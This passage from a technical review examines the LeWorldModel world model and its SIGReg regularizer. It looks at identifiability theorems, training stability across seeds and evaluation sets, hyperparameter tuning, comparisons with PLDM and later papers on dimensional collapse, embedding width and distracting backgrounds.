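The assumption that all variables share the same ρ is probably often false. In the earlier world with two numbers, x₁ had ρ = 0.9 and x₂ had ρ = 0.5. The quadratic (x₁² − 1)/√2 has a correlation over time of 0.81, so it is more predictable than x₂.

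This is a problem for LeWM's kind of loss too. With the best predictor, an encoder that stores x₁ and x₂ has a prediction loss of 0.94, as before, while one that stores x₁ and the quadratic has a loss of 0.19 + 0.34 = 0.53. The second encoder discards x₂ completely, but it still satisfies whitening because its coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. An exact Gaussian constraint would rule it out, because the quadratic never falls below −0.71.

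Klindt and colleagues observed the same substitution in training. When they gave the variables different speeds, the encoder stored a quadratic function of the slow variable instead of the fast variable. Under whitening, recovery requires the smallest ρ to exceed the square of the largest.

### What if training is only approximately optimal?

Real training never reaches the exact optimum, so Klindt and colleagues also bound the error of an approximate solution:

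E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)²,  with D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ))

Here δ is how far the loss exceeds that of a linear encoder with the same total variance, and ε is the distance between the covariance matrix and the identity. For the coordinate that is 20% quadratic, δ is 0.036, D is 0.2 and ε is 0. The bound is then 0.24, close to the actual error of 0.21.

The bound becomes weak when successive frames are nearly identical. At ρ = 0.99, the same δ would give D = 1.8, more than the coordinate's variance. Every encoder predicts well when almost nothing changes, so in that case a low loss is little evidence that the encoder is linear.

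### A simulated arm

The most informative test used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The hidden variables were the shoulder and wrist angles, and the encoder turned each image into two numbers. Klindt and colleagues trained the encoder with LeJEPA's loss on two kinds of data.

In one, they sampled the angles from a Gaussian and moved them according to the theorem's transition. R² rose from 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.9 and above. The other used LeWM's own Reacher dataset, in which a trained policy moves the arm towards goals. The table shows results for pairs of images separated by different numbers of frames.

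| Frames apart | ρ, shoulder / wrist | R², angles from embedding (shoulder / wrist) | R², embedding from angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 / 0.996 | 0.73 / 0.01 | −0.47 |
| 8 | 0.992 / 0.982 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.981 / 0.963 | 0.63 / 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 32 | 0.959 / 0.928 | 0.62 / 0.81 | 0.45 |

On the policy's data, R² reached 0.80 and 0.87 for the single joints when a probe predicted the angles from the embedding, which is the usual direction. The paper's summary that R² never exceeded 0.5 is true only of the last column, which measures how well a linear formula predicts the embedding from the angles. The encoder did clearly worse than on Gaussian data, but its embedding still encoded the angles.

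Klindt and colleagues interpret the gap as support for the converse theorem, but acknowledge that the policy's data violated several assumptions at once. The angles were not Gaussian, the joints moved at different speeds, and the wrist had a limited range. The evaluation images were Gaussian samples in both conditions, so encoders trained on the policy's data also faced a change of distribution.

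The joints' different speeds may explain much of the pattern. In a Gaussian world, a quadratic function of the shoulder angle would have a correlation of about 0.998 between frames 2 apart, above the wrist angle's 0.996, and the wrist angle was almost unrecoverable at that spacing. At 32 frames, the quadratic's correlation would be 0.920, below the wrist angle's 0.928, and the wrist angle was recovered with an R² of 0.81. This is only a rough check because the real angles weren't Gaussian, but it suggests that frame spacing can determine which variables an encoder keeps.

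### Adding a predictor

LeWM uses a learned predictor, but the theorem does not include one. Klindt and colleagues therefore trained encoders with and without a predictor for a world with eight hidden variables. R² was 0.989 without a predictor, 0.987 with a linear one and 0.988 with a small neural network. The linear predictor also converged to multiplication by ρ, the correct answer.

They had no proof for this case and worried that a flexible predictor might compensate for a nonlinear distortion of the embedding without increasing the prediction error. In the Gaussian world, the Hermite formulas seem to rule this out, because the distortion also changes the target, and no predictor can do better than the expected next embedding given the true state. For a coordinate of degree d, the error is at least 1 − ρ^(2d), which at ρ = 0.9 is 0.19 for a linear coordinate and 0.34 for a quadratic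 one.

Actions are harder to handle because a policy can make the variables depend on one another and change how they are distributed. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning with the embeddings gives the same plan as planning with the true variables if the encoder has already recovered those variables up to rotation and the model has the correct dynamics. This holds because rotation doesn't change squared distance to a goal. They do not settle whether training on actions will find the correct dynamics.

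### The wrong number of dimensions

The theorem also assumes that the embedding has exactly as many coordinates as the world has hidden variables. When the world had eight hidden variables and the embedding had fewer than eight coordinates, the encoder kept some directions of the hidden space almost intact and dropped the rest. With four coordinates, for example, it recovered about half of the variation.

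A Push-T image, by contrast, depends on about five numbers (the pusher's position and the block's position and angle), while LeWM's embedding has 192 coordinates. In the experiments with more coordinates than variables, recovery generally stayed high, but what happened to the extra coordinates depended on how the variables mapped to observations. In one world they collapsed, so that a 16-coordinate embedding varied along only about eight directions. In the other, they encoded nonlinear functions of the variables.

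### Recovering individual variables

A rotation is harmless for LeWM's planner, but it makes inspecting or changing a single variable harder. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that should slide a cup while keeping a nearby knife still. If one coordinate mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, changing it affects both.

A loss that depends only on the distribution of embeddings cannot undo the mixing, because an isotropic Gaussian stays the same when rotated. DSReg instead uses which parts of the observation each variable affects. Suppose one variable affects measurements 1 and 2, and another affects measurements 3 and 4, for a total of four dependencies. After a 45° rotation, each coordinate affects all four measurements, for a total of eight. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest dependencies. The search can run after training,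 so it also works on existing models.

Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers every variable, up to order and sign, given a representation already correct up to rotation. The proof also assumes that no two variables affect exactly the same set of measurements and that the effects of different variables don't cancel out. The first condition is mild in general but can be a problem for raw pixels. As the block in Push-T moves around, its horizontal and vertical positions affect practically the same pixels, so pixels alone probably wouldn't be enough to separate the two.

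### What is "provable" about LeWM's protection against collapse?

*LeWorldModel* says its method has "provable anti-collapse guarantees". The proof concerns SIGReg's minimum. When SIGReg is computed over every direction and the full distribution of embeddings, it is zero only for N(0, I), which has the same variance in every direction. Embeddings that are constant or confined to fewer dimensions therefore can't minimize it. Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, as the sample grows and the directions cover the sphere ever more densely, the largest directional statistic will detect any departure from the target.

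LeWM's small batches are far from that limit, and Das and Chaudhari found that embeddings that lack some dimensions can then pass the test. On Push-T, the exact minimum is also unreachable, because a smooth function of five numbers can't fill a 192-dimensional space.

SIGReg is only one of the loss's two terms, and the minimum of their sum depends on λ. In the one-number world with batches of 128, complete collapse has the lowest total loss whenever λ is below about 0.0009. LeWM uses λ = 0.1, which is about a hundred times higher. That is reassuring, but the threshold was calculated for a toy world, and no theorem gives a safe value for real images.

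The proofs also don't show that gradient descent will find the minimum. In the arm experiment, about 36% of runs without batch normalization collapsed to constant outputs, even though the loss included SIGReg. Klindt and colleagues called batch normalization critical for stable training. This rate doesn't carry over to LeWM, because their encoder was a small convolutional network and LeWM's projector contains batch normalization. But the result makes it more plausible that LeWM's stability depends on batch normalization as well as on SIGReg.

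A run can also minimize SIGReg and still produce useless embeddings. When Klindt and colleagues set λ to 0.5 in a world with two variables, the embeddings had almost exactly the required covariance, but R² was close to zero because the prediction loss was too weak to make the embeddings describe the world.

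## How stable is the training, and is there really only one setting to tune?

No theorem guarantees that LeWM's training produces a useful model, so the evidence for its stability is experimental. *LeWorldModel* claims that training is reliable across random seeds and that λ is the only setting that needs tuning, but nearly all of its evidence for these claims comes from Push-T.

### How reliable is the 96%?

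The researchers trained LeWM, PLDM and DINO-WM with three random seeds each and tested every model on the same 50 trajectories. Each goal was the state recorded 25 steps after the start, and the planner had 50 steps to reach it. On average, LeWM succeeded 96.0% of the time (with a standard deviation across seeds of 2.83 percentage points), DINO-WM 92.0% (1.63) and PLDM 78.0% (5.0).

With 50 trajectories, each success adds two points to the score. The only scores that fit LeWM's mean and standard deviation are 94, 94 and 100 or 92, 98 and 98, so its best and worst runs differed by three successes. None of the runs collapsed, and the 18-point lead over PLDM is too large for variation between seeds to explain.

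The paper also concludes that PLDM varies more from seed to seed, but three runs per method can't establish that. If both methods varied equally, PLDM would still look at least this much more variable about a quarter of the time by chance. A model that succeeds 96% of the time also has little room to vary.

Using the same trajectories for every model makes the comparison fair, but it hides how much a score depends on which 50 trajectories the researchers picked. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz, 2026) tested the released LeWM model, without retraining it, on ten sets of 50 episodes. Success averaged 86.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points between sets. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.8 points at that success rate, so the score on a single set can easily be five points off the average, and occasionally ten.

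*Σ-LeWM* (Zu, Przystupa and colleagues, 2026) also varied the training seed. It tested the released model and two models newly trained with the released recipe, each on five sets of 50 episodes. *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) found a similar drop across LeWM's four tasks, from an average of 85.8% with the original seed to 81.2% over seven seeds. Those seeds probably changed only the evaluation.

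| Evaluation | LeWM models tested | Episodes per model | Push-T success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LeWorldModel* | 3 | 50, the same for all | 96.0 ± 2.8 |
| Zu and colleagues | 3, including the released one | 250 | 90.0 ± 5.7 |
| Oberweger and colleagues | The released one | 500 | 86.4 ± 5.2 |

LeWM's success rate on Push-T is therefore probably closer to 90% than to 96%. This isn't evidence of unstable training, since most of the spread comes from the choice of episodes. Zu and colleagues did find real instability in SMWM, a world model that relies on inverse dynamics. On the navigation task Two-Room, one of its three training runs reached the goal in only 20% of episodes, fewer than random actions did, while the other two reached it in 99.6%. LeWM had no such failure on any of its four standard tasks.

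### What do the loss curves show?

On Push-T, LeWM's prediction loss fell steadily during training, while SIGReg dropped sharply at the start and then leveled off. Several of PLDM's terms moved up and down noisily. *LeWorldModel* attributes the difference to the number of terms, since LeWM doesn't have to balance the competing gradients of several regularizers. (PLDM's tuned loss had five active terms, not seven, because two had a weight of zero.)

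A fully collapsed batch scores about 50 times as high on SIGReg as a Gaussian one, so if the SIGReg curve levels off near the Gaussian value, the embeddings have not collapsed completely. The prediction curve is much weaker evidence, because the loss in the one-number world also fell smoothly all the way to collapse.

Even in a model that hasn't collapsed, low prediction error doesn't guarantee good planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* compared three LeWM models on Two-Room, including the released one. Their one-step prediction errors differed by a factor of seven. The more accurate models did better on nearby goals, but on distant goals the two most accurate ended up farther from the goal than random actions did, and the least accurate planned best.

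In the same reproduction, the validation loss was inflated by up to 300 times while the training loss was flat or falling, which can make healthy training look broken. This happened because validation uses the averages that batch normalization stores during training, and these lag behind while the weights are still changing. If a unit's values have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the stored mean is off by 0.5, the normalized values are off by five standard deviations. The released model doesn't have this problem because its stored variances aren't small enough to cause it.

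### How much does λ matter?

Success on Push-T stayed above 80% for λ from 0.01 to 0.2, with a peak near 0.09, and fell sharply at 0.5. This twentyfold range is wide for a loss weight, but PLDM averaged 78%, so LeWM may have little advantage near the ends of the range. The code also probably multiplies SIGReg by the batch size, in which case the range applies only to batches of 128.

The one-number world helps explain why a small λ is tolerable. At λ = 0.01, the best variance for the embedding is about 0.63, compared with 0.94 at λ = 0.1, so the embedding is narrower but far from collapse. This toy world doesn't explain the failure at λ = 0.5, where its best variance is 0.99. Its encoder has only one coordinate, which it can fill with the state, whereas LeWM has to spread a handful of facts about the scene over 192 coordinates. The paper suggests that at λ = 0.5 SIGReg overwhelms the prediction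 loss. Klindt and colleagues' encoder failed in the same way at λ = 0.5.

The safe range for λ can also shift when the loss includes other terms. Zu and colleagues added losses for predicting several steps ahead, predicting backward in time and recovering the action. With λ at 0.09, their model succeeded on 90% of Push-T episodes. Halving λ made no real difference (88%), but doubling it to 0.18 lowered success to 76%, even though 0.18 is within the range that worked for LeWM. A single comparison on Push-T isn't enough to locate the limit exactly.

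### Which other settings matter?

*LeWorldModel* reports that changing SIGReg's number of random directions or integration points made little difference on Push-T. Replacing the Vision Transformer with ResNet-18, a convolutional network, barely changed the result either. But several other settings outside SIGReg had a large effect.

| Setting | Values | Push-T success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor dropout | 0 / 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.5 | 78.0 / 96.0 / 85.3 / 66.7 |
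| Predictor size | Tiny / small / base | 80.7 / 96.0 / 86.7 |
| Added reconstruction loss | No / yes | 96.0 / 86.0 |
| Encoder | Vision Transformer / ResNet-18 | 96.0 / 94.0 |

Dropout switches off a random share of the predictor's units at each training step, which discourages the predictor from relying too heavily on any one of them. Without dropout, LeWM's success rate was 78%, the same as PLDM's average, so LeWM would have no advantage over PLDM even with λ tuned perfectly. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the success rate was well below 78%.

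The predictor can be too small or too large. The paper suggests that the middle size best balances capacity and stable optimization, but it tested only three sizes, so the best one could lie between them.

Success also dropped when the embedding had fewer than about 184 coordinates, and leveled off above that. LeWM uses 192. The paper doesn't explain why the threshold is so surprisingly high, given that a Push-T image depends on about five numbers.

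The result for reconstruction is less certain. Adding a decoder and a reconstruction loss lowered success by ten points, but the standard deviation across seeds rose to 7.5. The paper attributes the drop to the encoder keeping visual details that planning doesn't need, which was LeCun's original argument for leaving reconstruction out.

Other papers varied how far ahead the model predicts. Gao and Xu trained a version of LeWM in which each prediction covers 25 actions instead of five, and its success rate on Push-T fell from 96% to 80%. They also added a multi-step loss, which trains LeWM to predict several steps in a row from its own outputs, as it has to do when planning. Average success over the four tasks fell from 85.8% to 79.0%. Zu and colleagues tried a similar loss and found little change on Push-T, 88.9% compared with 90.0%. Their test used more seeds and episodes, so the multi-step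 loss is probably less harmful than Gao and Xu's result suggests.

In every row of the table, the published setting has the highest score. If the researchers chose their settings by testing on the same 50 trajectories, the 96% partly comes from picking the best of many noisy scores. The paper doesn't describe how they chose dropout or the predictor's size, but such selection would help explain why later evaluations came out lower.

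"One hyperparameter" can only mean one loss weight, because LeWM also needs suitable values for dropout, predictor size, embedding dimension, learning rate, batch size and the time between frames. PLDM needs most of these too, so having one loss weight instead of six does simplify tuning. *LeWorldModel* reports keeping each method's hyperparameters fixed across environments, but LeWM's predictor received three frames of history on Push-T and one on Two-Room.

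### Is tuning LeWM really that much cheaper?

*LeWorldModel* gives the number of training runs needed for tuning as O(log n) for LeWM and O(n⁶) for PLDM, where n is the number of values to try for each weight. With ten values per weight, an exhaustive search over PLDM's six weights takes a million runs, while a bisection search over LeWM's λ takes about four.

This comparison combines two differences, the number of weights and the search method. An exhaustive search would take ten runs for λ and a million for PLDM's six weights. Tuning PLDM's weights one at a time with the faster method would take a few dozen runs, but it might miss the best combination because some of the weights interact, such as those for temporal similarity and temporal variance. Practitioners rarely search exhaustively over six settings, so a million runs isn't a realistic estimate of what tuning PLDM takes.

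Bisection also depends on how the success rate changes with λ. It tests the middle of a range to find which side the best value is on, but you can't tell from a success rate of 85% alone whether λ is too low or too high. The search has to compare at least two values of λ and discard the part of the range beyond the worse one. This is safe only if the success rate rises to a single peak and then falls, and if the difference between the two success rates is larger than the noise.

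With 50 episodes per model, the noise is often larger. If one value of λ has a true success rate of 92% and another 96%, the worse one would score higher about one time in seven when each is tested on a separate set of 50 episodes. Choosing it would lower the true success rate by only four points. λ is easy to tune mainly because many values work reasonably well, and a coarse search would also find one of them. The paper reports a sweep over λ, not a bisection.

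### Did PLDM get a fair chance?

The researchers tuned PLDM's loss weights with a limited search. They started from the values in its public code, tested 256 combinations on Push-T and kept the one that did best on held-out data. The chosen values were 18 for variance, 12 for covariance, 0.2 for temporal similarity, 0.7 for temporal variance and zero for both temporal covariance and inverse dynamics.

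256 combinations allow only about 2.5 values per weight if spread evenly over six weights. A full grid of four values for each of four weights also has 256 combinations, so the search may have left the other two weights at zero. The paper doesn't specify the grid. If the search never tried a positive weight for inverse dynamics, its final weight of zero isn't evidence that the term was useless.

On Push-T, the search over PLDM's loss weights covered far more combinations than the number of λ values the paper reports for LeWM. It is less clear how well PLDM's settings outside the loss were tuned. Changing dropout alone moved LeWM's score by as much as 29 points, and the paper reports no comparable test for PLDM, so PLDM's best score with a well-chosen predictor could be higher than 78%.

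On the other tasks, the comparison is less favorable to PLDM. Sobal and colleagues had tuned PLDM's weights for each environment and dataset, always with a positive weight for inverse dynamics, but the LeWM researchers used the Push-T weights everywhere. They also kept LeWM's λ fixed, so the results show how well each method transfers after being tuned on a single task. That is the relevant comparison for someone who can't tune on every new task, but it doesn't show how well PLDM could do on the robot-arm tasks with weights chosen for them.

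The size of LeWM's lead also depends on the planner. The main results use the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, keeps the best and draws new ones close to them. With this method, LeWM succeeded 96% of the time and PLDM 78%. *LeWorldModel* also tested planners that improve a single plan by following the gradient of its predicted distance to the goal. With the Adam optimizer, the rates were 84% and 80%, so LeWM's lead shrank from 18 points to four. With plain gradient descent, they were 26% and 4.7%. LeWM still leads by 96% to 80% when each model uses its best planner, but the success rates reflect the planner as well as the quality of the training.

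*stable-worldmodel* reports nearly the same results as the original paper for the cross-entropy method, 94% for LeWM and 78% for PLDM. All five of LeWM's authors also worked on the platform, so this isn't independent confirmation. When the starts and goals came from recordings of random actions instead of expert ones, both models succeeded 50.8% of the time. LeWM's lead on Push-T may therefore be limited to situations that resemble its training data.

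The independent evaluations by Oberweger and colleagues and by Zu and colleagues support the claim that LeWM trains reliably. They don't support the claim that it trains better than PLDM, its closest predecessor, because neither evaluation includes PLDM.

### What happens when outsiders rebuild it?

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* reimplements LeWM for Two-Room and shows how it can fail even with a sensible λ. The reimplementation at first followed only the released configuration files, which omit four conventions in the original code. That code gives the predictor all five actions between two frames, widens the action encoder to ten inputs to fit them, standardizes the actions and normalizes pixel colors. At that stage, the reimplementation used one action out of every five and did none of the rest.

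The missing actions did the most damage. The movement implied by the single action was wrong by a median of 25.6 units, although the agent typically moved only 13.3 units between frames. The training loss reached about 0.30 in the first epoch and changed by less than 4% over the next nine. Two runs with half the usual λ and a fifth of the usual learning rate also failed. After the author corrected all four conventions, the loss after ten epochs was 36 times lower.

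Even in the unsuccessful runs, a linear probe recovered the agent's position almost perfectly after one epoch. The encoder had learned a good representation, but the predictor couldn't learn the dynamics from the wrong actions. SIGReg can therefore prevent collapse in a model that is useless for planning, and tuning its weight won't help if the fault is in the data. The corrected model reached 94% of its goals on Two-Room, compared with 84% for the released one on the same 50 episodes. That difference could be chance, because it comes from a single training seed.

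Oberweger and colleagues replaced the camera images with simulated laser scans, which record the distance to nearby surfaces. Their model, Point-LeWM, keeps LeWM's predictor design and two losses. It succeeded on 83.6% of Push-T episodes, close to the 86.4% they measured for the original LeWM, and came within four points of it on the other three tasks.

That result is also close to a test of whether SIGReg needs help from batch normalization, because Point-LeWM's encoder uses only layer normalization. Point-LeWM didn't collapse, whereas many of Klindt and colleagues' runs without batch normalization did, though they used a different network. Batch normalization in the encoder is evidently not essential for every model of this kind. But Oberweger and colleagues report variation only between evaluation sets, so their results don't show how often such training would fail with other seeds.

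*LeMario* (Bai, 2026), a smaller project, reimplemented LeWM from scratch and trained it on 737,134 frames from 32 levels of Super Mario Bros., with the same two losses and λ = 0.1. On episodes it hadn't trained on, the model used the actions and predicted five steps ahead better than strong baselines, including one that predicted no change, which is hard to beat when neighboring frames look almost the same. The planner could move Mario to within a few pixels of a nearby goal, but it couldn't reliably get him over the first major obstacle.

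## Can embeddings pass the Gaussian test and still lose what matters?

A batch of embeddings can be spread out enough to get a low SIGReg score without filling the whole space or describing what the planner needs. Both problems have appeared in experiments, some on LeWM and some on the image models it borrows from.

### Missing dimensions that a batch can't reveal

Das and Chaudhari tried to construct embeddings that pass SIGReg without being isotropic Gaussian. They confined batches of 256 embeddings in a 64-dimensional space to random r-dimensional subspaces, then moved the points by gradient descent to minimize SIGReg. They also scored 1,000 batches from a true isotropic Gaussian and rejected any optimized batch that scored above the 95th percentile of the Gaussian scores.

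Every batch with r = 48 passed, although a quarter of its dimensions were empty. With r = 32, 90% still passed. The batches with r = 48 also scored lower than all 1,000 Gaussian ones, because a random sample is always a little uneven and the optimized points were not. A statistician would find such a low score suspicious, but in training it lowers the loss.

Testing along more random directions didn't help, but larger batches did. With 1,024 embeddings, SIGReg rejected the batches with r = 48. To see why, suppose the embeddings spread equally over r of d dimensions, with the same total variance as the target. Along a random direction, their variance is 1 on average, but it differs from one direction to the next, with a variance of

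2(d − r) / (r(d + 2))

These differences are the only sign of the missing dimensions. They are harder to detect in a finite batch because the measured variance of N numbers drawn from N(0, 1) fluctuates, with a variance of about 2/N. SIGReg can detect the missing dimensions only if the differences are clearly larger than these fluctuations, and the size of neither depends on the number of directions.

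For LeWM, with d = 192 and batches of 128, the two quantities are equal at r ≈ 76, so SIGReg would have trouble telling embeddings that fill 76 dimensions from those that fill all 192. With batches of 1,024, the figure would be about 161. These figures are calculated from the rule, not measured on LeWM. Optimized batches can pass with even fewer dimensions. At r = 32 in the experiment, the first quantity was almost four times the second, and most batches still passed. The same ratio in LeWM corresponds to about 28 dimensions.

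But an encoder can't arrange the embeddings of each batch individually, because the frames are combined differently at every step. Das and Chaudhari's own Proposition B.1 shows that the expected SIGReg score is higher for random samples from a Gaussian with missing dimensions than for samples from one that fills the space. Over many fresh batches, the gradient therefore favors full rank, even if a single batch isn't enough to prove that any dimensions are missing.

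That pressure is weak at LeWM's settings. By the formula in the proposition, filling only 76 dimensions raises the expected score from 1.06 to about 1.30, which adds 0.024 to the loss at λ = 0.1. Suppose the 116 missing dimensions would have held facts that are harder to predict than the rest. If the predictor's unexplained share of variance is more than about four percentage points higher for them, leaving them out lowers the total loss. (This assumes that the prediction loss averages over coordinates.)

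Das and Chaudhari also found uneven embeddings in real training. They used the participation ratio,

PR = (tr C)² / tr(C²)

where C is the covariance matrix and tr adds up its diagonal. It equals the number of dimensions if the variance is the same in all of them, and is smaller otherwise. On Tiny-ImageNet, a small image dataset, a 64-dimensional encoder trained with SIGReg had a participation ratio of 22.6 after 40 epochs and 40.0 after 200. The 10,000 validation images behind these figures are far too many for sampling noise to explain the gap. But a ratio of 40 doesn't mean that 24 dimensions were empty, since very unequal variances would give the same number.

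### PolarReg

Das and Chaudhari's replacement for SIGReg, PolarReg, uses the lengths of the embeddings and the angles between them. If directions are uniform in 64 dimensions, the squared inner product of two of them averages 1/64, or 0.0156. For a batch of 256 embeddings that lies in 48 dimensions, the average is at least 0.0170 for any arrangement of the points. This small gap is about 11 times the standard deviation that chance produces.

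Using angles doesn't remove the limit that batch size sets. In a batch of 128, directions confined to 77 dimensions can be as far apart, on this measure, as random directions in 192 dimensions. For LeWM, the guarantee would therefore cover only collapse to fewer than 77 dimensions.

PolarReg also drops the Gaussian's requirement that length and direction be independent, a requirement that conflicts with LeJEPA's prediction loss. Das and Chaudhari prove that dropping it can't cause collapse if lengths and directions each have the right distribution. In 192 dimensions, the mean squared value along any direction would then stay between 0.86 and 1.14. Dropping the requirement also makes length informative. A linear classifier on a PolarReg encoder correctly classified 76.7% of all ImageNet validation images and 91.8% of the tenth with the longest embeddings.

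In its final form, PolarReg computes a slightly better position for each embedding and pulls the embedding toward that position, with a stop-gradient on the target. On ImageNet, a ViT-L encoder trained with PolarReg reached 77.2% accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 75.6% for LeJEPA. After 400 epochs it reached 78.8%, compared with 77.0% for VISReg, a variant of LeJEPA that uses a different test on the projections. PolarReg used the same two step sizes in every experiment.

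Some of the SIGReg runs also collapsed. These collapses began with an update whose gradient looked ordinary but which moved the embeddings far from their target. Gradient clipping, which LeWM uses, was a poor remedy because the right threshold differed tenfold between datasets. Limiting the size of each optimizer step to twice the recent median prevented every observed collapse, and PolarReg didn't need the limit.

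All of this evidence comes from image classification. A planner measures distances between embeddings, so if hard-to-predict frames got shorter embeddings, the distances between them would shrink too. We couldn't tell from a classifier's accuracy whether that hurts planning.

### Why does LeWM do worse in the simplest world?

Two-Room is the simplest of LeWM's four tasks. A dot has to move through a door to a target in the other room, and LeWM is worse at this than its rivals. *PhyLatent* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured a success rate of 83.2% for LeWM over six evaluation seeds, and lists 97% for PLDM and 100% for DINO-WM from the original comparison.

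*LeWorldModel* suggests that the scene is too simple for SIGReg. Only the dot's position changes, and two numbers describe it, but SIGReg pushes the encoder to produce 192 uncorrelated coordinates. The encoder can do this only by computing increasingly complicated functions of the same two numbers.

The paper's probe results seem to contradict this. A linear probe recovered the dot's position from LeWM's embeddings as accurately as from PLDM's, and a small neural network recovered it almost perfectly. *LeWorldModel* concludes that its embedding is just as informative as PLDM's and that the problem is elsewhere, perhaps in the dynamics model or the planner.

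Both explanations can be right, because a probe and a planner use the embedding differently. A linear probe can pick out the two directions that track position and ignore the other 190, while the planner adds up squared differences over all of them. If every coordinate has variance 1, this sum averages 384 for two unrelated frames, and the two position directions contribute only 4 of that, about 1%. The other coordinates still help when positions are close, since they change smoothly, but for distant positions they are close to arbitrary, so a step toward the goal may not reduce the sum at all.

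Zeng and colleagues found evidence of this when they checked whether distances between LeWM's embeddings rank the differences between physical states correctly. In Two-Room, the embeddings contain the position, but the distances between them barely reflect it. The ranking was wrong in 47.7% of comparisons, which is presumably not much better than guessing.

Having few degrees of freedom can't be the whole explanation, because a Push-T image depends on only about five numbers and LeWM does well on Push-T. Push-T did have a lower error rate in the same test, 38.4%. The best evidence that embedding width matters comes from *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models*, which retrained LeWM with different widths and tested each on 200 new episodes with three seeds.

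| Coordinates in the embedding | Two-Room success (%) | Push-T success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 95.0 | not reported |
| 96 | 92.2 | 89.3 |
| 192 | 88.2 | 92.7 |
| 384 (with a larger encoder) | 83.2 | 92.8 |

As the embedding gets wider, success falls steadily in Two-Room but rises and then levels off on Push-T. We would expect this if the right width depends on how much the embedding has to describe, and it supports *LeWorldModel*'s explanation better than anything in the original paper.

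PhyLatent, a version of LeWM with five additional losses, succeeded in 96.8% of Two-Room episodes without narrowing the embedding. It keeps SIGReg, the architecture and the planner, so a wide embedding can evidently work in a simple world if something besides SIGReg helps shape what it encodes.

### Letting the model choose its width

Choosing a width by hand for each task would bring back some of the tuning that LeWM was meant to avoid. *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models* instead trains one wide embedding whose first few coordinates are useful by themselves. Its model, ALeWM, adds a small network that takes a sequence of frames and selects a number k from a fixed list, such as 8, 16, 32, ..., 192. The predictor receives the first k coordinates, with the rest set to zero, but must predict all 192 coordinates of the next embedding.

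This pushes the encoder to put the most useful information first. Suppose one block of coordinates can lower the prediction error by 0.5 and another by 0.1, and that the predictor always receives the first position but receives the second only half the time. The average reduction is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 with the more useful block first and 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 with it second.

Ordinary SIGReg would work against this, because it pushes every coordinate toward the same variance. ALeWM uses a modified version, MixSIGReg, whose target is a mixture. For each k, the first k coordinates follow a standard Gaussian and the others are exactly zero. The target variance of a coordinate is therefore the probability that k is large enough to include it. If the eight widths on the list were equally likely, the first eight coordinates would have variance 1 and the last 32 would have variance 1/8.

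A small experiment with two damped oscillators shows what this changes. Their positions and velocities form a four-number state, which the model observes through ten measurements. LeWM recovered the state with an R² of 0.980 when it had four coordinates, 0.930 with six, and 0.904 with eight. ALeWM had eight coordinates, but its first four alone gave 0.983. Extra coordinates generally did little harm to recovery in experiments by Klindt and colleagues, so the damage seems to depend on the world and the setup.

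When planning, ALeWM chooses k based on the starting frame and the goal, and keeps it fixed for the whole episode. It measures distance to the goal using only the first k coordinates.

| Task | LeWM, 192 coordinates (%) | ALeWM (%) | Average k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 88.2 | 100.0 | 8 |
| Push-T | 92.7 | 96.0 | 53 |
| Reacher | 83.7 | 85.8 | 49 |
| Robot arm and cube | 68.7 | 79.0 | 16 |

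The gain is largest in Two-Room, as expected if excess width is the problem. On the cube task, comparing the full prediction with the full goal embedding still gave 75.2%, so most of the improvement there came from parts of the method other than measuring distance over fewer coordinates. In Two-Room, k was 8, the smallest value on the list, even though a position takes only two numbers, so k is not a count of the variables in the scene.

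### When backgrounds crowd out motion

Two-Room contains too little information to fill 192 coordinates, but a cluttered scene can contain more than they can hold. An encoder can then satisfy both of LeWM's losses by storing only the fixed background. Increasing λ doesn't help, because SIGReg doesn't distinguish between background and motion.

Sobal and colleagues had shown this failure with moving dots and VICReg. In *Motion-Guided Contrastive Regularization for Latent World Models*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether LeWM has the same weakness. In the task with a robot arm and a cube, they replaced everything at least a meter from the camera with a photograph from ImageNet. Each episode had its own photograph, which stayed the same throughout. They did not change the arm, the cube, the actions, the physics or LeWM's training settings.

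LeWM's success rate fell from 74% to 52%. With about 50 test episodes per condition, that drop could be partly due to chance, but the probe results are harder to dispute. A small neural network that predicted the gripper's position from the embedding was off by 2.7 cm on average with the original background and by 13.0 cm with the photographs. For the cube, the error rose from 1.3 cm to 10.5 cm. Unlike in Two-Room, much of the information was unavailable even to a flexible probe. Chen and colleagues call this static collapse.

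PLDM, which has loss terms against static content, fell only from 65% to 62%. DINO-WM fell from 78% to 68%, so distracting backgrounds can also hurt a frozen encoder with broad pretraining.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to compare frames from the same episode, which all share a background. The model predicts how the embedding will change, ẑ_{t+1} − z_t. An additional loss trains this predicted change to match the direction of the change to the real next frame, rather than the changes to six other frames from the episode. The background can't distinguish these frames, so the encoder has to represent the arm and the cube.

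Some of the other six frames may show nearly the same movement as the real next frame, and pushing those away would be wrong. The method therefore uses optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between two images, to measure how similar two movements are. Frames with similar movement count as partly correct answers.

| Training losses besides prediction | Cube with photographs (%) | LIBERO-Object (%) |
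|---|---|---|
| SIGReg (LeWM) | 52 | 14 |
| SIGReg and comparison, only the next frame correct | 56 | 34 |
| Comparison with optical flow, no SIGReg | 58 | 14 |
| SIGReg and comparison with optical flow | 78 | 54 |

LIBERO-Object is a robot task with several objects in the scene, most of which don't matter for any one goal. LeWM almost always failed at it even without artificial photographs, so the weakness isn't limited to a contrived test. In the table, removing SIGReg undid most or all of the gain, so it remains useful. On the four simpler tasks, the extra loss changed success by at most two points.

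The method needs a pretrained network to estimate optical flow during training, though not during planning. It also assumes a still background. Moving leaves, the example originally used to argue for JEPAs, would also create flow and could cause errors.

### Straight paths and still ones

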